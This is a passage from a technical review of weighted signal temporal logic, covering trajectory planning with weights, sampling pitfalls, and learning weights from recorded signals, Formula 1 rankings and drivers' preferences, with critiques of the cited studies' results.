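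The dissertation's printed wSTL rule for the new encoding is worth checking before implementation. It multiplies the score by the factor on the way down to the predicates, which amounts to dividing each margin by its factor. On the track, this would require 5 − x ≥ r/3 and x − 3 ≥ 2r/3, so the robot would stop at 4.33 metres, closer to the stop line than without weights. The dissertation's own trajectories keep further from the obstacle with the larger weight, so the error may be in the text and not in the software.

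The other detail is that the printed constraints for plain STL can reject a trajectory that satisfies the formula. For example, "(x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0) or w ≥ 0" holds with a score of 1 when x = 10, y = −1 and w = 1. The solver has to select the alternative w ≥ 0, which limits the score to 1. The variable shared by x and y is then 0, and the lower bound in the predicate rule forces the score to be at least 10. No score meets both conditions. Removing the lower bound fixes this, and the bound is unnecessary because the solver already pushes the score upwards. The weighted version avoids the problem by using a separate score variable for each alternative.

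### How weights change the route

Weights affect the trajectory most clearly when the specification contains an "or". In one of Cardona Calderon's tests, a system with two state variables, both between −9 and 9, had to keep the second variable either at least 2 or at most −4 during steps 9 and 10. The largest possible margin is 7 in the upper range and 5 in the lower. Without weights, the planner chose the upper range because of its wider margin. With weights of 0.2 on the upper range and 4 on the lower, and small penalties for control effort and distance from the origin, it chose the lower range.

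In the 2023 paper by Cardona, Kamale and Vasile, changing the weights sent a robot around one side of an obstacle or the other. The dissertation extends this to three obstacles, which the robot must avoid throughout while reaching a goal between steps 10 and 20. Cardona Calderon varied the weight of one obstacle from 0 to 1 in 20 increments and kept the other weights at 0.5. As the weight on the first obstacle rose above 0.5, the trajectories moved away from it and closer to the other two. Varying the weights on the other obstacles had similar effects.

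The route changed abruptly as the weight varied. Cardona Calderon measured the distance between neighbouring trajectories relative to the change in weight, and found the largest sideways difference near a weight of 0.5. Trajectories with weights above and below that value passed the second obstacle on opposite sides.

These weights were not extreme. If the planner uses the normalised factors, an obstacle with weight 1 beside three parts with weight 0.5 has the factor 0.6, and the others have 0.8. The heavier requirement then gets at most a third more margin than the others. Such a small shift can still change the whole route when two routes have nearly equal scores. A designer who adjusts a weight slightly to gain a few centimetres should therefore recompute the trajectory and look at it, because the robot may now go round the other side of a building. (The test also includes a weight of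 0, which wSTL does not allow.)

### Planning by gradient

Mehdipour and colleagues planned for a robot whose model is not linear. Its state is its position and heading, and each step moves it straight ahead by its speed v before it turns. It starts at (1, 1) on a map of 10 by 10 units, facing the opposite corner. It has to do the following:

- visit region A, at the lower right, or region B, at the upper left, between steps 1 and 10;
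- visit region C, at the upper right, between steps 11 and 20;
- stay out of an unsafe square from 3 to 6 in both directions;
- stay on the map.

The paper used sequential quadratic programming, a gradient-based method that starts from a guess for all the inputs and solves a series of simpler approximations to the problem. The robot went through A to reach C when A had a weight of 2 and B had a weight of 1, and through B when the weights were swapped. Each computation took about 1.2 seconds in Matlab on a laptop-class processor.

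A and B are mirror images as seen from the start, so both routes take the same control effort and any difference in weights should decide between them. The test does not show how much extra effort a weight of 2 can justify, but the exact minimum and maximum give a rough estimate. At the centre of a region the margin is 1, so the visit scores 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B. The control penalty is 0.05 · J, so the preference for A disappears if the route to B lowers J by 6.7. One step at the top speed of 2 adds 2 to J, so the robot would choose B if that route saved about three and a half such steps.

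Gradient methods work with curved motion and large formulas, but they improve the trajectory they start with. If the first guess passes the unsafe square on the left, moving the route to the right means pushing it through the square, which lowers the score. The method can therefore stop at the best route on the left even when a route on the right would score higher. Raising the weight on the preferred region increases the pull towards it but does not remove this barrier. A designer can start the method from several guesses, or use an MILP with a simplified linear model to choose the side and then refine that route with the full model.

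### Between the samples

All of these planners check the formula only at sampled times. Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second, the planner samples its position once a second, and a fence occupies the track from 3 to 4 metres. The robot is at 2.5 metres at one sample and at 4.5 metres at the next. Both samples have a margin of 0.5 metres, so the score is positive even though the robot drove through the fence between them.

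A milder version of this is possible in the 2020 case study, where the robot can move up to 2 units per step. It could go from (2.9, 5.0) to (4.0, 6.1). Both points are 0.1 outside the unsafe square, but the midpoint is 0.45 inside it.

Requiring a larger margin at each sample can prevent violations between samples, but at 2 metres per second and one sample per second the margin has to exceed 1 metre, which blocks every doorway up to 2 metres wide. Sampling ten times a second reduces the margin to 10 centimetres but gives an MILP ten times as many time steps and binary variables.

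For "eventually", sampling instead makes the planner too strict. A robot that passes through its target region between two samples has completed its task, but the planner does not count the visit and may send it on a longer route.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, add the formula to the model of the motion. For an "always" over an interval of length L, with the margin y(t), the model gets two extra state variables:

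- V starts at 0 and grows at the rate min(y, 0)²/L, so it ends as the average squared violation.
- G starts at 1 and changes at the rate G · ln(max(y, 0)² + δ)/L, so it ends as the geometric mean of max(y, 0)² + δ. The small constant δ prevents the logarithm of zero.

The score √(c + G) − √(c + V), where c is another small constant, is a continuous-time form of the smooth score by Uzun and colleagues. For "eventually", the positive and negative margins swap roles. "Until" needs one pair of variables for the waiting period and another for the switch.

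The planner computes V and G together with the motion by numerical integration, so a violation between two planning steps affects the result. It then uses successive convexification, which means solving a convex approximation of the problem around the current trajectory and repeating from the new trajectory. The method is still local and depends on the first guess in the same way.

The fence example shows why a safety rule should rely on V alone. The robot spends half a second inside the fence and gets at most 0.5 metres deep. Over a 10-second interval this gives V = 0.0042, so a planner that requires V to be zero rejects the trajectory. If the robot's margin outside the fence has a geometric mean of 1 metre and δ is one millionth, G is 0.50. This is far larger than V, so the combined score is positive even though the robot drove through the fence. Because the half-second makes up only 5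 percent of the interval, δ would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁷ to turn the score negative.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe acknowledge that the construction is inexact for any fixed δ. For critical rules they recommend a small buffer and more emphasis on V, and they describe dropping G as the limiting case. A buffer makes sense even then, because solvers treat very small numbers as zero. If the solver accepts V up to one millionth over those 10 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second can dip 3 centimetres into the obstacle and back out. A buffer of 5 centimetres would cover this.

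Another version evaluates the formula at all the intermediate points of the numerical integration. It needs no δ and is exact up to the accuracy of the integration, but the planner has to store or recompute many more derivatives. Other planners restrict the path to Bézier curves, which are smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. These planners put conditions on the control points that cover the whole curve.

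In continuous time, the weight is a function ω(t) that multiplies the rates of V and G. The definition allows ω to be zero, but a designer should avoid this for an "always" rule. A violation while ω is zero adds nothing to V, so the rule no longer applies during that time.

### From a known model to a real robot

In all of these computations, the planner has an exact model of how the system will respond. Cardona Calderon's model includes a term for a constant disturbance, but the test sets it to zero. The results therefore support only the claim that weights guide a planner whose model is correct.

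Weights also change which model errors the plan can tolerate. The robot on the track plans to stop at 3.67 metres with weights and at 4 metres without them. It crosses the stop line if it travels 36 percent further than planned with weights, or 25 percent further without them. It misses the loading zone if it falls short of the planned distance by 18 percent with weights, or 25 percent without them. The weighted plan is better if crossing the line is dangerous, but a robot whose wheels slip will more often fall short.

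Replanning at every step corrects such errors before they add up, provided the solver is fast enough. A controller that acts five times a second has 0.2 seconds to compute each plan, but in the 2020 case study a single plan took 1.2 seconds on the hardware of the time.

A learned model of the motion, such as a neural network that predicts the next state, would make both kinds of planning harder. In an MILP, each network unit with the common ReLU activation (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) can need a binary variable at every step, so 100 units over 20 steps can need 2,000. A gradient method can use the network directly, but it searches for inputs with a high predicted score, and some of those inputs score well only because the prediction is wrong. The 2020 case study and the dissertation's obstacle tests use neither learned models nor physical robots, so they don't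 measure how large these errors would be.

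## Weights learned from recorded signals

The planners in the previous section need a designer to supply the weights. In parametric wSTL, the designer fixes only the formula, including its time bounds and thresholds, and an algorithm looks for the positive weights that best fit a set of recorded signals. The signals can be labelled good or bad, compared in pairs by preference, or completely ranked.

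Choosing weights by hand is hard partly because there are so many. Each time step under an "always" or "eventually" has its own weight, so a specification for a 53-lap race can have over 200. The effect of each weight also depends on the units and on the other weights. Judging which of two drives was better is usually easier than choosing a numerical weight for lane keeping.

### A neural network made of operators

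An early learning method comes from *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*. Each unit of the network computes the score of one part of the formula. Predicate units take the signal at a single time step, and operator units take the scores of their parts. For "and" and "always", the score is a weighted average,

(w̄₁·s₁·r₁ + … + w̄_N·s_N·r_N) / (w̄₁·s₁ + … + w̄_N·s_N), with s_i = e^(−r_i/σ).

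The factor s_i is largest for the part with the lowest score, so with equal weights and a small σ the average is close to the minimum. Flipping signs gives the scores for "or" and "eventually". Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the predicate's coefficients and threshold, while the formula's structure and time intervals stay fixed. A recording with label l (1 or −1) and score r adds e^(−ζ·l·r) to the training loss, where ζ is a positive constant. This term grows quickly when the score has the wrong sign.

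The score can fall when a part improves, although the paper claims it never does. With σ = 1 and equal weights, parts of 0 and 2 score 0.24, while parts of 0 and 3 score 0.14. The score is also unsound. If a requirement holds by 1 at fifteen of sixteen steps and fails by 0.5 at the other, the "always" formula scores 0.65. This tolerance can help classify noisy sensor data, but it would give a clearly positive score to a robot that came too close to a person at one step.

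The only test used office measurements of temperature, relative humidity, light, carbon dioxide and humidity ratio, taken every minute for about two weeks in February 2015. The task was to tell whether the room was occupied. The paper divided the data into 16-minute windows in which the room was either occupied or empty throughout, with 744 for training and 186 for testing. The formula was "always[0,15] π", with the predicate π to be learned.

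The network's accuracy was 99.46 percent, or one error in 186. Four standard methods, including logistic regression, made no errors, and the worst, a decision tree, made three. The data set is too easy to show much about accuracy. Training was much faster, though, taking 0.385 seconds against 269.7 seconds for an earlier method that learned an unweighted STL formula.

The main argument for the network is that people can read the rule it learns. The learned predicate combines all five measurements, but if the readings enter it unscaled, only light has much effect at ordinary indoor values. The rule then counts the room as occupied when the light reading is above about 131, which means when the lights are on. An engineer can see at once that this rule will fail when somebody leaves the lights on overnight.

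The time weights are less informative than they look. The largest, 0.117, is nine times the smallest, 0.013, but the room's state never changes within a window, so there is little reason for one minute to be more informative about it than another. The pruning results support this. Keeping only the two largest of the sixteen weights raised the number of errors from one to three, and keeping eight added none. A second pruning method learns an on-off gate for each weight and penalises gates that stay open. With four weights left, it made two errors, compared with three when the four largest weights were kept.

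Pruning is dangerous for a safety rule because the monitor ignores any time step with zero weight. The paper suggests that, after pruning, a monitor for package deliveries could check just two of five steps. If the formula instead required a robot to keep its distance from people, the monitor would not check that distance at the other three steps.

*Weighted Graph-Based Signal Temporal Logic Inference Using Neural Networks* (Baharisangari, Hirota and colleagues, 2021) extends the weights to neighbouring places and uses a neural network to select between "always" and "eventually". The network predicted rain for 49 Australian regions with 81.69 percent accuracy, compared with 76.14 percent for a decision tree and 84.73 percent for an ordinary neural network. On simulated data about lockdowns in Italy, it and the three comparison methods all reached 100 percent. For Albury, the largest weights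 fell on Melbourne Airport and Mount Ginini, and Baharisangari and colleagues conclude that conditions at those two places best indicate rain in Albury.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network*, trained a network that learns a formula's structure and time intervals as well as its weights. It recognised damaged bearings with test errors between 0 and 4.5 percent. They print the learned formulas without the weights "since they do not help interpret the faults".

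Several later networks learn formulas for classification without focusing on weights. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) does not need a fixed formula structure, and *Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks* (Li and Tron, 2024) handles more than two classes. More freedom can make the result harder to read, and *TLINet* (2024) criticises an earlier method of this kind for learning the timing in a black-box network.

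### Turning products into sums

Karagulle and colleagues (2025) learn weights by exact optimisation. They use the multiplied-weight score, in which every weight on the path from the outermost operator down to a predicate multiplies that predicate's margin. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* calls the product of these weights the base weight. The base weight is a constant in planning when the weights are known, but when they are unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns, which an MILP does not allow. Earlier work therefore used gradient descent or random sampling, neither of which guarantees the best fit.

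The paper illustrates its method with the formula "eventually[3,5] (0 ≤ x ≤ 5)" and the signal 5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2. Only the last three values, at steps 3 to 5, fall in the window. We can show the products by treating the range as an "and" of x ≥ 0, with weight a, and 5 − x ≥ 0, with weight b. The three steps have weights w₃, w₄ and w₅.

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Margin of x ≥ 0 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
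| Margin of 5 − x ≥ 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Unweighted score of the "and" | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The unweighted score of the whole formula is 2. The "and" at step 3 is negative, and no positive weight can change that, so step 3 can never supply the maximum. Structural pruning removes it together with both of its predicates. In general, the algorithm starts at the outermost operator and removes every branch whose score does not have the same sign as the whole formula. Here everything under steps 4 and 5 is positive and stays, which leaves the score

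max( w₄ · min(4a, b), w₅ · min(2a, 3b) ).

This still contains products such as w₄ · a. All remaining margins are positive, so the algorithm can take logarithms, which turn products into sums and leave the order of numbers unchanged. The logarithm of the score is

max( ln w₄ + min(ln a + 1.39, ln b), ln w₅ + min(ln a + 0.69, ln b + 1.10) ).

The unknowns are now ln w₄, ln w₅, ln a and ln b, and the formula only adds them to known constants. The problem also uses binary variables to encode the minimum and maximum, and one more for each pair of recordings to mark whether the pair is ordered correctly. This gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that maximises the number of correctly ordered pairs. Exponentiating the solved unknowns gives the weights, which are always positive.

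Suppose someone prefers this signal to another with the values 2, 4 and 6 at steps 3 to 5, and a and b are both 1. The first signal scores max(w₄, 2w₅) and the second max(2w₃, w₄). The first ranks higher exactly when w₅ > w₃ and 2w₅ > w₄, so a single answer gives the solver two constraints on the weights. Success at step 5 must count for more than success at step 3, and for more than half as much as success at step 4.

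For a signal that violates the formula, pruning keeps the negative branches. The algorithm then takes logarithms of the absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum. Weights never change a score's sign, so a pair in which one signal satisfies the formula and the other violates it provides no information for choosing the weights. If a person preferred the violating signal, the pair counts as an error whatever the weights are.

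The paper's logarithmic version of the rule for "until" swaps the two sets of weights relative to its main definition, so an implementer should check the rule.

The paper also proposes learning from demonstrations by choosing the weights that maximise the sum of the demonstrations' scores. This works poorly if all demonstrations satisfy the formula, because raising a weight then never lowers a score. Setting every weight to its upper limit is therefore always an optimal solution, but it expresses no preference. Learning from comparisons avoids this problem because raising one signal's score may also raise the score of the signal it should rank above. Both of the paper's experiments use comparisons or rankings.

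### Three sets of preferences for a robot

The first experiment reuses the map from Mehdipour and colleagues' planning example, where a robot visits region A or B, continues to C and avoids an unsafe square. Karagulle and colleagues drew ten random sets of weights, planned a trajectory for each, and grouped the trajectories into five pairs. They then made three sets of preferences between the trajectories in each pair. The second set reversed one preference from the first, and the third reversed all five. For each set of preferences, they learned weights and planned a trajectory that maximised the resulting score.

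The paper presents the differences between the three trajectories as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preferences. But five comparisons leave a wide range of weights that fit equally well, and a slight change in weights can move a planned route a long way, as in Cardona Calderon's obstacle tests. So two runs on the same five answers might also have produced different trajectories. A stronger test would repeat the learning on the same answers and check the learned score on new pairs.

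A planner that uses learned weights must also use the score they were learned with, because the same weights can have opposite effects under the two min-max scores.

### Ranking Formula 1 drivers

The second experiment uses real data from Formula 1, a car-racing championship. The aim was to find weights that rank the cars in the order in which they finished. The formula joins five requirements with "and":

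- **Progress:** at some point, the share of laps completed is at least 0.
- **Grid position:** the car is in 20th place or better at the start and on the first lap.
- **Gap:** the difference in lap time to the car in front is at most 30 seconds.
- **Lap time:** each lap takes at most 150 seconds, after subtracting time in the pits and the effect of fuel weight, which is 3.3 seconds for a full tank of 100 kg.
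- **Pit stops:** each stop takes at most 30 seconds.

The gap and lap-time requirements do not apply while a safety car or yellow flag slows the race. In a field of 20 cars, every car meets the first two requirements, so they only supply margins.

The training data came from the races at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the test data from the 2025 race. The data exclude the 2023 race because a false start shortened it by two laps. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs of cars ranked in the right order, so guessing would give about 50 percent.

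The comparison method, random sampling, comes from an earlier driving study by the same authors. It draws 10,000 sets of weights and keeps the one that fits the training data best. The table gives its mean and standard deviation over 1,000 repetitions. The MILP solver started from the best of 10,000 random samples and had four hours to improve on it.

| Formula | Method | Training, finishers only | Test, finishers only | Training, all cars | Test, all cars |
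|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With lap times | Random sampling | 86.7 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 2.6 | 81.2 ± 0.8 | 78.8 ± 10.4 |
| With lap times | MILP | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Without lap times | Random sampling | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 78.9 ± 10.0 |
| Without lap times | MILP | 93.9 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The MILP fits the training races better than random sampling in every case, by 4 to 9 percentage points. On the test race, this advantage mostly disappears. Among finishers, the MILP scores 0.8 points below the mean for random sampling, a difference of one or two pairs of cars. With all cars and lap times included, it scores 6.5 points above the mean, but random sampling varies by 10 points from run to run. All the test figures come from a single race, so they give little support to the paper's claim that the weights carry over to future seasons.

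Without lap times, the MILP's accuracy on all cars falls from 90.2 percent in training to 64.7 percent on the test race. Karagulle and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty on large weights or a better formula. Random sampling stays at 78.9 percent with the same formula. Searching harder for the best fit seems to have reduced test accuracy, which is plausible with more than 150 weights and only three training races.

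The paper acknowledges that the solver, with its four-hour limit, may not have found the best possible weights, and the table suggests that it did not. If every car meets the lap-time limit, a very large weight on that requirement keeps it from determining the score, so the full formula can reproduce any ranking that the shorter one can. Its best possible training accuracy should therefore be at least as high, but the reported accuracy was 1 point lower for finishers and almost 5 points lower for all cars. Either the solver ran out of time, or the limits and penalty on the weights kept it from choosing better ones, or some cars broke the lap-time limit.

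The experiment also used the learned weights to predict the final order from the laps completed so far. For finishers, accuracy passed 85 percent after fifteen laps but must have dropped later, since the same formula reaches only 81.7 percent on the complete race.

### Reading a learned weight

Karagulle and colleagues read the learned weights as an order of importance. For finishers, grid position comes first, followed by lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car in front and progress. When all cars are included, lap times come first, followed by progress, grid position, pit stops and the gap. They suggest that racing teams could use these rankings to plan strategy.

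Under the multiplied-weight score, this reading is right in only half of the cases. Raising one part's weight has these effects on how often that part sets the score:

| Operator | Signal satisfies the formula | Signal violates the formula |
|---|---|---|
| and, always | less often | more often |
| or, eventually | more often | less often |

The five racing requirements are joined by "and", and most finishers probably satisfy all of them because the limits are loose. Suppose a car's scaled margin is 0.6 for grid position and 0.4 for lap time, with weights of 3 and 1. The products are 1.8 and 0.4, and the smaller one is the score, so lap time determines it. Grid position would determine the score only if its margin fell below 0.13. The requirement with the largest weight may therefore matter least for the ranking.

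The weight on the "and" is also only one factor in a base weight. Multiplying the grid position's weight by 10 and dividing the weights on its two time steps by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but it can move grid position from last to first in the order of importance. The limits and the penalty on the weights narrow the choice between such equivalent solutions, so the order depends on those settings as well as on the races.

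Removing a requirement and relearning the weights gives better evidence of how much it matters than the importance ranking does. For finishers, lap times rank second in importance, yet removing them leaves test accuracy at 81.7 percent. For all cars, lap times rank first, and removing them lowers test accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. The ranking therefore agrees with the removal test only when all cars are included.

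One can also look up which predicate and time step determine each recording's score. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* calls the path to this predicate the critical path. If lap times determine the score for 15 of 20 cars, they matter for the ranking, whatever their weight. Running the solver from several starting points would show whether this result is stable.

### Rankings that no weights can produce

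Learning adjusts only the weights, so it cannot correct errors that come from other parts of the formula. A car that starts in 20th place has a margin of zero on the grid requirement, so its score can never be positive. Even if it finishes tenth, it still ranks below every car with a positive score. Changing the limit from 20 to 21 would fix this.

A more basic problem is that finishing order depends on total time, a sum over laps, while "always" takes a minimum and so responds only to the lap with the smallest weighted margin. A driver who loses 10 seconds on one lap loses the same total as a driver who loses 0.2 seconds on each of 50 laps, but the formula gives them very different scores unless the weights happen to keep the slow lap from setting the minimum. This may be why more laps did not improve the predictions, since a single slow lap late in the race can determine the score for the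 whole race.

*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* studies such limits in general. Its smallest example is the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" with four signals, each lasting a single step:

| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| y | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 8 |

All four signals satisfy the formula, and there are 24 ways to rank them. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. As the ratio changes, the order shifts gradually from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 3, 2, 1. No weights put both extreme signals, 1 and 4, above the two balanced ones. Only 6 rankings are reachable. The paper lists 7, but two of these would need the weight on y to be both larger and smaller than the weight on x, and the list omits the ranking 3, 2, 4, 1.

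Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 rankings reachable, because each copy has its own weights and the signals no longer have to share one set. Using "and" instead makes no more rankings reachable than the original formula does. Both versions mean the same as the original, so an engineer can make a formula more flexible without changing what counts as safe.

The paper gives a mixed-integer linear program that searches for weights under which all signals score the same and each score depends on a different predicate or time step. If such weights exist, small adjustments can produce every ranking. In a robot navigation task, a realistic specification failed this kind of test on a set of similar trajectories, although it could rank other sets of that size in every order. People who compare similar drives may therefore express preferences that the formula cannot represent.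 An engineer can run the test before collecting any preferences and add a predicate or a copy where it fails. Each addition brings more weights to fit, however, and in the Monza results a formula learned from only three races overfit badly.

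## Weights learned from people's choices between drives

People differ in how hard they like a car to brake and how much room they want around it, so a manufacturer may want to fit an automated car's driving style to its passenger. Copying the passenger's own driving does not work well, because many people want an automated car to drive differently from how they do. Asking people to choose between drives avoids this problem, but some will choose illegal behaviour. At a stop sign, for example, a person may prefer a rolling stop, where the car slows down without halting.

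In a driving study published in 2024, Karagulle and colleagues tried to learn such preferences without letting them override the traffic rules. An engineer first writes the rules as a wSTL formula with unknown weights. A participant then watches pairs of simulated drives that all obey the rules and picks one from each pair. The algorithm looks for weights that give the preferred drive the higher multiplied-weight score in as many pairs as possible. Because weights cannot change a score's sign, a rolling stop still ranks below every full stop with a positive score.

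### Why the search can be bounded

The weights can be any positive numbers, which leaves an infinite range to search. But multiplying all weights on the outermost weighted operator by the same positive number α changes no ranking, as noted earlier, because

min(αw₁r₁, αw₂r₂) = α · min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂),

and the same holds for a maximum.

The algorithm can move the scale of the weights on inner operators outwards. In the earlier example, "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)", the "and" had weights of 1 and 2, and the "eventually" had weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2.

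1. Divide the "and" weights by the larger one, which gives 0.5 and 1.
2. Multiply the "eventually" weights by 2 to compensate, which gives 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4. The example signal still scores 6.
3. Divide the "eventually" weights by the largest one, which gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. The signal now scores 1, and every other signal's score is also a sixth of what it was.

In a larger formula, the same steps run from the innermost operators outwards until no weight exceeds 1. So if some set of weights reproduces all of a participant's choices, a set with every weight between 0 and 1 does too.

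### Random sampling and gradient descent

The number of correctly ordered pairs jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. Karagulle and colleagues tried two ways around this.

Random sampling draws 1,000 sets of weights between 0 and 1 and keeps the set that orders the most training pairs correctly. It also requires the two scores in each pair to differ by more than 5 percent of the range of all scores, so a planner that later uses the weights will follow the preferences more reliably.

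To make the problem smooth enough for gradient descent, the method replaces the minimum and maximum with soft versions, and the count of errors with a curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the preferred drive's lead grows. Scaling up all the weights would also increase the lead without improving any ranking, so a second term penalises weights that grow beyond their initial size. The study set the sharpness of the soft functions to 10¹⁰, which brings back the weak gradients of the exact minimum and maximum and probably explains some of the problems described below.

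### The pilot study

Six men and two women, aged 25 to 35, took part. One scene had a stop sign. The other had a pedestrian on a crossing, and the car had to stay behind the crossing and below a speed limit until she had left. For each scene, the researchers simulated 100 rule-following drives and made 50 pairs, leaving out drives that looked too much alike.

They split each participant's answers at random into 35 pairs for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times. They also ran two standard methods on the same answers. The Bradley-Terry model gives each drive a value and predicts a more certain choice when the values are further apart. A support vector machine (SVM) classifies the difference between two drives. Both methods used the frequency content of a drive's signals and the drive's unweighted STL score.

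| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wSTL, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| wSTL, gradient descent | 80.2% | 72.4% | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| SVM | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Random sampling did best on the test pairs in both scenes, but it beat the SVM at the stop sign by only 0.3 percentage points, or about one of the 400 answers for that scene. Its lead of 2.7 points in the pedestrian scene is larger but still small for a study of eight people. The results support the claim that a rule formula with fitted weights predicts choices about as well as the standard methods.

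The training figures are much less informative than the test figures. If 1,000 sets of weights ordered the pairs independently of one another, the best set would match about 27 of 35 choices made by coin flip, or 77 percent. Real sets of weights overlap, so the effect is weaker, but only the test figures show that the method learned something about the participants.

Gradient descent did worse on the stop-sign test pairs, even with the best of eleven starting points. It was also much slower, and it converged so slowly on the more complex pedestrian formula that Karagulle and colleagues left it out. Their exact mixed-integer method came later.

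Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice. All the methods predicted less accurately for people who contradicted themselves more often, so some of the remaining error comes from inconsistent answers, and no choice of weights could remove it.

### Rule-breaking drives

Karagulle and colleagues also simulated 100 rule-breaking drives and paired each with a rule-following one, but only for one participant and the stop-sign scene. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each method ranked the rule-breaking drive higher.

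| Method | Trained on the 50 rule-following pairs | Trained on 50 mixed pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| wSTL, random sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 60% | 13% |
| SVM | 69% | 0% |

The zeros for wSTL follow from the formula before anyone answers a question, so one could object that they are not a finding. Training accuracy for wSTL rose from 92 to 96 percent when the 50 mixed pairs were added, as it would if the weights still got 46 of the original 50 pairs right and the formula automatically got the 50 new ones right.

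Karagulle and colleagues agree that the property holds "by construction" and say they intended this. Recordings of real violations are scarce and simulated ones may be unrealistic, so if a method has to learn safety from examples, those examples may not include the violation that matters. The SVM's perfect result on 50 pairs does not guarantee a correct result on the next pair.

This is a good reason to put the rules in a formula, but the formula does not need weights for this. An engineer could check each drive against the plain STL formula and let the SVM rank only the drives that pass. This would also never rank a rule-breaking drive above one that follows the rules. The advantage of wSTL is that it gives a planner a single score to maximise, whereas it is unclear how a planner would use the SVM.

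The guarantee also depends on the formula being correct. The printed stop-sign rule is "eventually always (x − x_stop ≥ 0 and v = 0) and always (v ≥ 0)", where x is the car's position and v its speed. If x increases in the direction of travel, as it does in the pedestrian rule, this requires the car to stop at or beyond the sign, although the text describes stopping before it. The clause "always (v ≥ 0)" also has a margin of zero whenever the car stands still, so every correct stop would score zero under any weights. The program ranked the drives, so it must have handled this clause differently.

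### Choosing the next question

Fifty comparisons were tiring for participants. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore choose each question in light of the earlier answers. The algorithm draws a fixed collection of weight sets and starts by treating them as equally likely. It then repeats these steps:

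1. For every remaining pair of drives, calculate how much an answer would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the weights.
2. Ask about the pair with the largest expected reduction.
3. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weight sets that predicted the answer and lower that of the others.
4. Stop when one set reaches a probability of 99 percent or the questions run out.

If a weight set gives two drives the scores r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Doubling the outermost weights doesn't change the ranking of the drives, but it moves these probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The algorithm therefore scales up the outermost weights until the less likely answer to every question has a probability of at most u.

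With a small u, the algorithm treats each answer as almost certainly correct. In simulations with u near zero, the chosen weights matched nearly all the answers given but predicted answers for the other pairs poorly. The study with people used u = 0.36, for which a theorem in the paper guarantees that the chosen weights agree with the best-fitting set on at least 56 percent of the questions, which means at least 7 out of 12. This guarantee is weak, and the proof covers only the case where some set of weights in the collection matches every answer.

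To measure how many questions the algorithm needed, the researchers simulated people whose true weights were in the collection. The algorithm asked a median of 10 questions in both test scenes, compared with 25.5 and 24 when it picked questions at random. When the true weights were not in the collection, the chosen weights matched the simulated person's choices on 88 percent of all pairs in one scene and 83 percent in the other. These simulated people chose according to a wSTL score, so the runs show that the search is efficient but do not test whether real people choose this way.

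### Eleven people in a driving simulator

In the study with people, professional racing drivers recorded 17 rule-following drives for each of two scenes, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. Eleven participants watched pairs of these drives from the cabin of a large simulator and answered at most 12 questions per scene, out of 136 possible pairs. Each scene took less than 20 minutes. One overtaking record had to be discarded, leaving 21 of the 22 cases.

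The learned weights agreed with 94 percent of the answers used to choose them. Each participant then answered three more questions, which compared the drive with the highest learned score to the lowest-scoring drive, the median drive and a random drive. The weights agreed with 79 percent of these answers, or about 50 of 63, and with 86 percent in the 17 cases where the algorithm had reached its confidence threshold. In three of the other four cases, the weights matched at most one of the three answers, so low confidence was a useful warning.

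All three questions involved the top drive, so they tested whether the algorithm had found something the person liked but hardly tested the rest of the ranking. The study did not try another learning method or random questions on the participants, so the evidence that fewer questions suffice comes from the simulated people. The simulator's motion platform was also switched off, so participants could see a car brake hard but not feel it, even though the pedestrian formula includes acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

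That formula requires a distance of at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, a full stop, an acceleration of at most 10 and a jerk of at most 30. Any reasonable drive meets the last two limits, which Karagulle and colleagues included to give the formula more weights and so more room to express preferences. But whether extra weights help depends on the formula. For "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* reports the reverse of the earlier "and" example. Adding a copy joined with "and" lets the formula put four signals in every possible order instead of two, while a copy joined with "or" leaves the number at two.

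Comfort limits in the rule formula also become as strict as the safety rule. Suppose one drive reaches a jerk of 31 and another passes 1.5 metres from the pedestrian. Their margins are −1 and −0.5, so with equal weights the drive that passes too close ranks higher. Keeping the 2-metre rule in a separate hard constraint avoids this. The overtaking formula, by contrast, omits the speed limit that applies in the scene, so the ranking guarantee does not cover speeding.

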